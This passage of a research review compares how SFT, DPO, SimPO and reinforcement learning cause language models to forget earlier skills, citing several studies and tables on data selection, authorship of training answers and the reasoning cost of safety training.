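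Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL divergence predicts forgetting. They found a correlation of only 0.52 across the two small models, three tasks and three methods. But this figure combines tasks whose divergences are on very different scales. After SFT, the divergence was between 3 and 48 on MMLU and between 797 and 1,255 on Countdown. Within each task, their published numbers give correlations of 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

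Most of that correlation comes from the large difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. The version of SFT with the smaller divergence forgot less than the other version in only two of six comparisons. The divergence therefore predicts large differences in forgetting well but smaller ones poorly.

### Why DPO might still forget little

Thede and colleagues found little forgetting after DPO on fixed data. They also trained some of their legal models with GRPO, which uses the model's own answers. Average forgetting was similar to DPO's, but GRPO harmed instruction following more in some models. In their study, training on a model's own answers had no clear advantage over DPO on stored ones.

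One possible explanation is that SimPO has no reference policy. Shenfeld and colleagues used the loss

−log σ( log p(chosen) − log p(rejected) − 1 ),

which keeps pushing until the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the rejected response starts with a log-probability 50 higher. The weight on the push stays close to 1 for most of training and falls to 0.1 only after the gap has shifted by about 53. With DPO at β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 after a shift of 22, wherever the pair started. SimPO can therefore move a model much further on pairs that it initially ranks the wrong way round. On pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, SimPO barely trains at all, so the size of this effect depends on the data.

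The reinforcement learning runs didn't use a reference policy either, and their models forgot little. A model evidently doesn't need a reference policy when it learns from its own current answers, but the reference may matter more when the answers are fixed.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models with equal scores on the new task, while Thede and colleagues matched the amount of training, which favours DPO if it learns less from each example. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same range of learning rates for SimPO as for SFT. Developers often choose much lower rates for preference training, so this may have made SimPO look worse than it would in practice. But Thede and colleagues also used a single rate in their matched comparison and still found a large gap between DPO and SFT.

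A lower learning rate might also make SFT look better. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) reports that a lower rate can greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities while keeping a comparable score on the new task. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model only partly learned the new task, even with more passes over the data. The benefit probably depends on how much the new task requires the model to change.

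The starting models seem a less likely explanation. Both studies started with instruction-tuned models, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off with SFT in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training data differed more. Most of Thede and colleagues' preference pairs were general, so they gave the models practice in earlier skills, whereas the SimPO run used only chemistry.

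The results are compatible if forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves the model. Training on the model's own current answers would be one way to limit that movement, and DPO's reference policy would be another. This is only a plausible reading, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure how far DPO moves the model.

### DPO on a model's own answers and on borrowed ones

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (*CROCO*, 2026) directly tested how the authorship of training answers affects DPO. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, on about 20,000 general prompts in each of seven languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen response and the one scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected response. For comparison, they ran SFT on the highest-scoring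 responses alone.

They then repeated the experiment with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. The table shows how EuroLLM's average score in each language changed on tests of reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar. In all these runs, EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together.

| Language | SFT, own answers | SFT, borrowed answers | DPO, own answers | DPO, borrowed answers |
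|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.3 | −6.3 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | −0.9 | −3.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.2 | −6.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −2.1 | −6.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | −2.7 | −7.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +5.0 | −7.4 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | −0.9 | −10.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.0 | −6.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that DPO helped less when the model trained on answers it had not written itself. That difference averaged only 0.2 points, whereas the harm from SFT grew by almost 7 points with such answers.

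The effect on SFT may be partly due to the quality of the borrowed answers, which came from a model with a third as many weights. The gain from DPO may have been smaller partly because aya-3B's chosen and rejected responses differed less. Zhang and colleagues sampled them at a much lower temperature, which makes a model's output less varied.

Results for aya-3B also show that writing its own training answers does not protect a model during SFT. SFT on its own highest-scoring responses lowered aya-3B's average score by 7.4 points, while DPO on pairs of its own responses left the average almost unchanged. Because aya-3B wrote the answers for both methods, authorship can't explain the difference. The learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which might explain it.

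In a small test on Danish, Zhang and colleagues also had EuroLLM write new responses throughout DPO. This worked no better than using stored responses. They suggest that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, which would not be a problem when a program checks the answers. The result is tentative because this version used only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

Most of Olmo 3's reasoning scores rose after DPO on responses from two Qwen models, which is another counterexample to the idea that a model must learn from its own answers.

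### Which preference pairs cause forgetting

Some preference pairs do far more damage than others, even when the model being trained wrote none of the answers. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses that neither model had written.

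For each pair, they measured how much more likely the chosen response was than the rejected one under the reference policy, averaged per token. They expected large gaps in either direction to be risky. If the model already strongly favours the chosen response, it has little to learn from the pair, but DPO still pushes the two responses apart. If it strongly favours the rejected response, training has to change the model a lot to reverse that preference. They gave more weight to gaps favouring the chosen response, which had caused more damage in practice.

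They divided the data into five equal parts by this risk score and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. The table shows the average points lost across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, programming and arithmetic, and the gain in accuracy at ranking held-out preference pairs.

| Part of the data | General ability lost | Preference accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 |
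| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 |

The riskiest pairs caused the most forgetting even though the model learned the least from them, so forgetting was not simply a result of learning more. Pairs whose responses differed greatly in length also caused more forgetting. The fifth of pairs with the largest length differences caused a loss of 2.19 points, compared with 0.38 for the fifth with the smallest.

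Kim and colleagues combined these two measures with a third, based on how much vocabulary a pair shares with general benchmark data, and kept the safest 5% of the pairs. When they trained Llama to be harmless, its general score fell by 5.42 points with the full dataset and 0.93 with the selected pairs. But it fell by only 1.08 with a random 5%, so most of the improvement came from using less data. Selection mainly helped the model learn the preference, as accuracy rose by 10.82 points with the selected pairs and 7.00 with random ones. Selection reduced forgetting more clearly for Qwen, which lost 0.13 points with the selected pairs and 0.70 with random ones.

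### Safety training on reasoning models

The largest losses in distilled reasoning come from safety training with SFT. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that had learned to reason from worked solutions. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every request with the same kind of short trace followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, used long traces from a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

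The model's average on AIME, GPQA and MATH fell from 63.4 to 32.5 with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal score was lower than the 40.8 that the original Qwen model scored before reasoning training.

The researchers also tested SafeChain on two other reasoning models. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had learned from the same family of models that wrote the SafeChain traces. The table shows SafeChain's effect on GPQA accuracy and on the percentage of harmful requests each model answered harmfully.

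| | GPQA, before | GPQA, after | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

R1-Distill-Qwen lost only about one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar data does less harm. However, this model's safety also improved much less than s1.1's, so it may have forgotten less because it learned less. LIMO complicates that explanation, since it lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer. This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so one point is about two questions.

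Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having s1.1-7B rewrite each trace and answer in the safety data in its own words. They kept the original if a rewrite was too long or included comments on the task itself, then ran SFT on the resulting data. The table shows the effect on average reasoning and safety scores, which were 57.8 and 38.3 before safety training.

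| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting preserved much more reasoning with almost the same gain in safety, so this time the model had not simply learned less. But rewriting changed the structure of the traces as well as their author. DirectRefusal uses short traces in a fixed pattern, and R1-ACT has a rigid three-step structure. The benefit was much smaller with STAR-1, whose traces contain more detailed reasoning about safety policies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from replacing repetitive templates that could have taught the model to cut its reasoning short.

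Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As the share rose from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the trained model's answers to MATH problems became more similar to those it had given before safety training. They conclude that the loss of reasoning grows with the shift away from the model's original output. However, they measured that shift in the trained model's answers, not in the training data. A model that has stopped solving problems properly will write different solutions, so the shift could just as well be a result of the lost reasoning as its cause.

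### Unfamiliar text and unfamiliar reasoning

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports experiments with SFT on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. Scores on MMLU and instruction following mostly held up, but several models became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. This happened even when the answers came from stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

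The probability the model assigned to the answers before training only weakly predicted the damage. It assigned even lower probability to lists of numbers written by another model than to that model's chat answers, but training on the lists did much less harm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate another's style of reasoning, which it can't use as well as its own. Consistent with this, a small amount of SFT on the model's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its mathematical performance. Those chat answers are very unlikely to have retaught the mathematics, so the recovery is good evidence that the earlier SFT had redirected the skill rather than erased it.

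These experiments, like the safety studies, used only SFT. If style is the problem, DPO should be less affected when both responses in a pair have a similar style, because the style they share largely cancels out. This probably happened with Olmo 3's pairs. In the EuroLLM experiment, the same writer produced both responses in every pair, which might explain why authorship mattered so little there.

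The protection would be weaker when the two responses in a pair have different writers. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, which paired reference answers with the model's own, ordinary DPO made the model much worse at recalling facts it had just learned. With DPO, a difference in style within each pair may therefore affect forgetting more than whether the model wrote the answers, but none of these experiments varied style and authorship separately.
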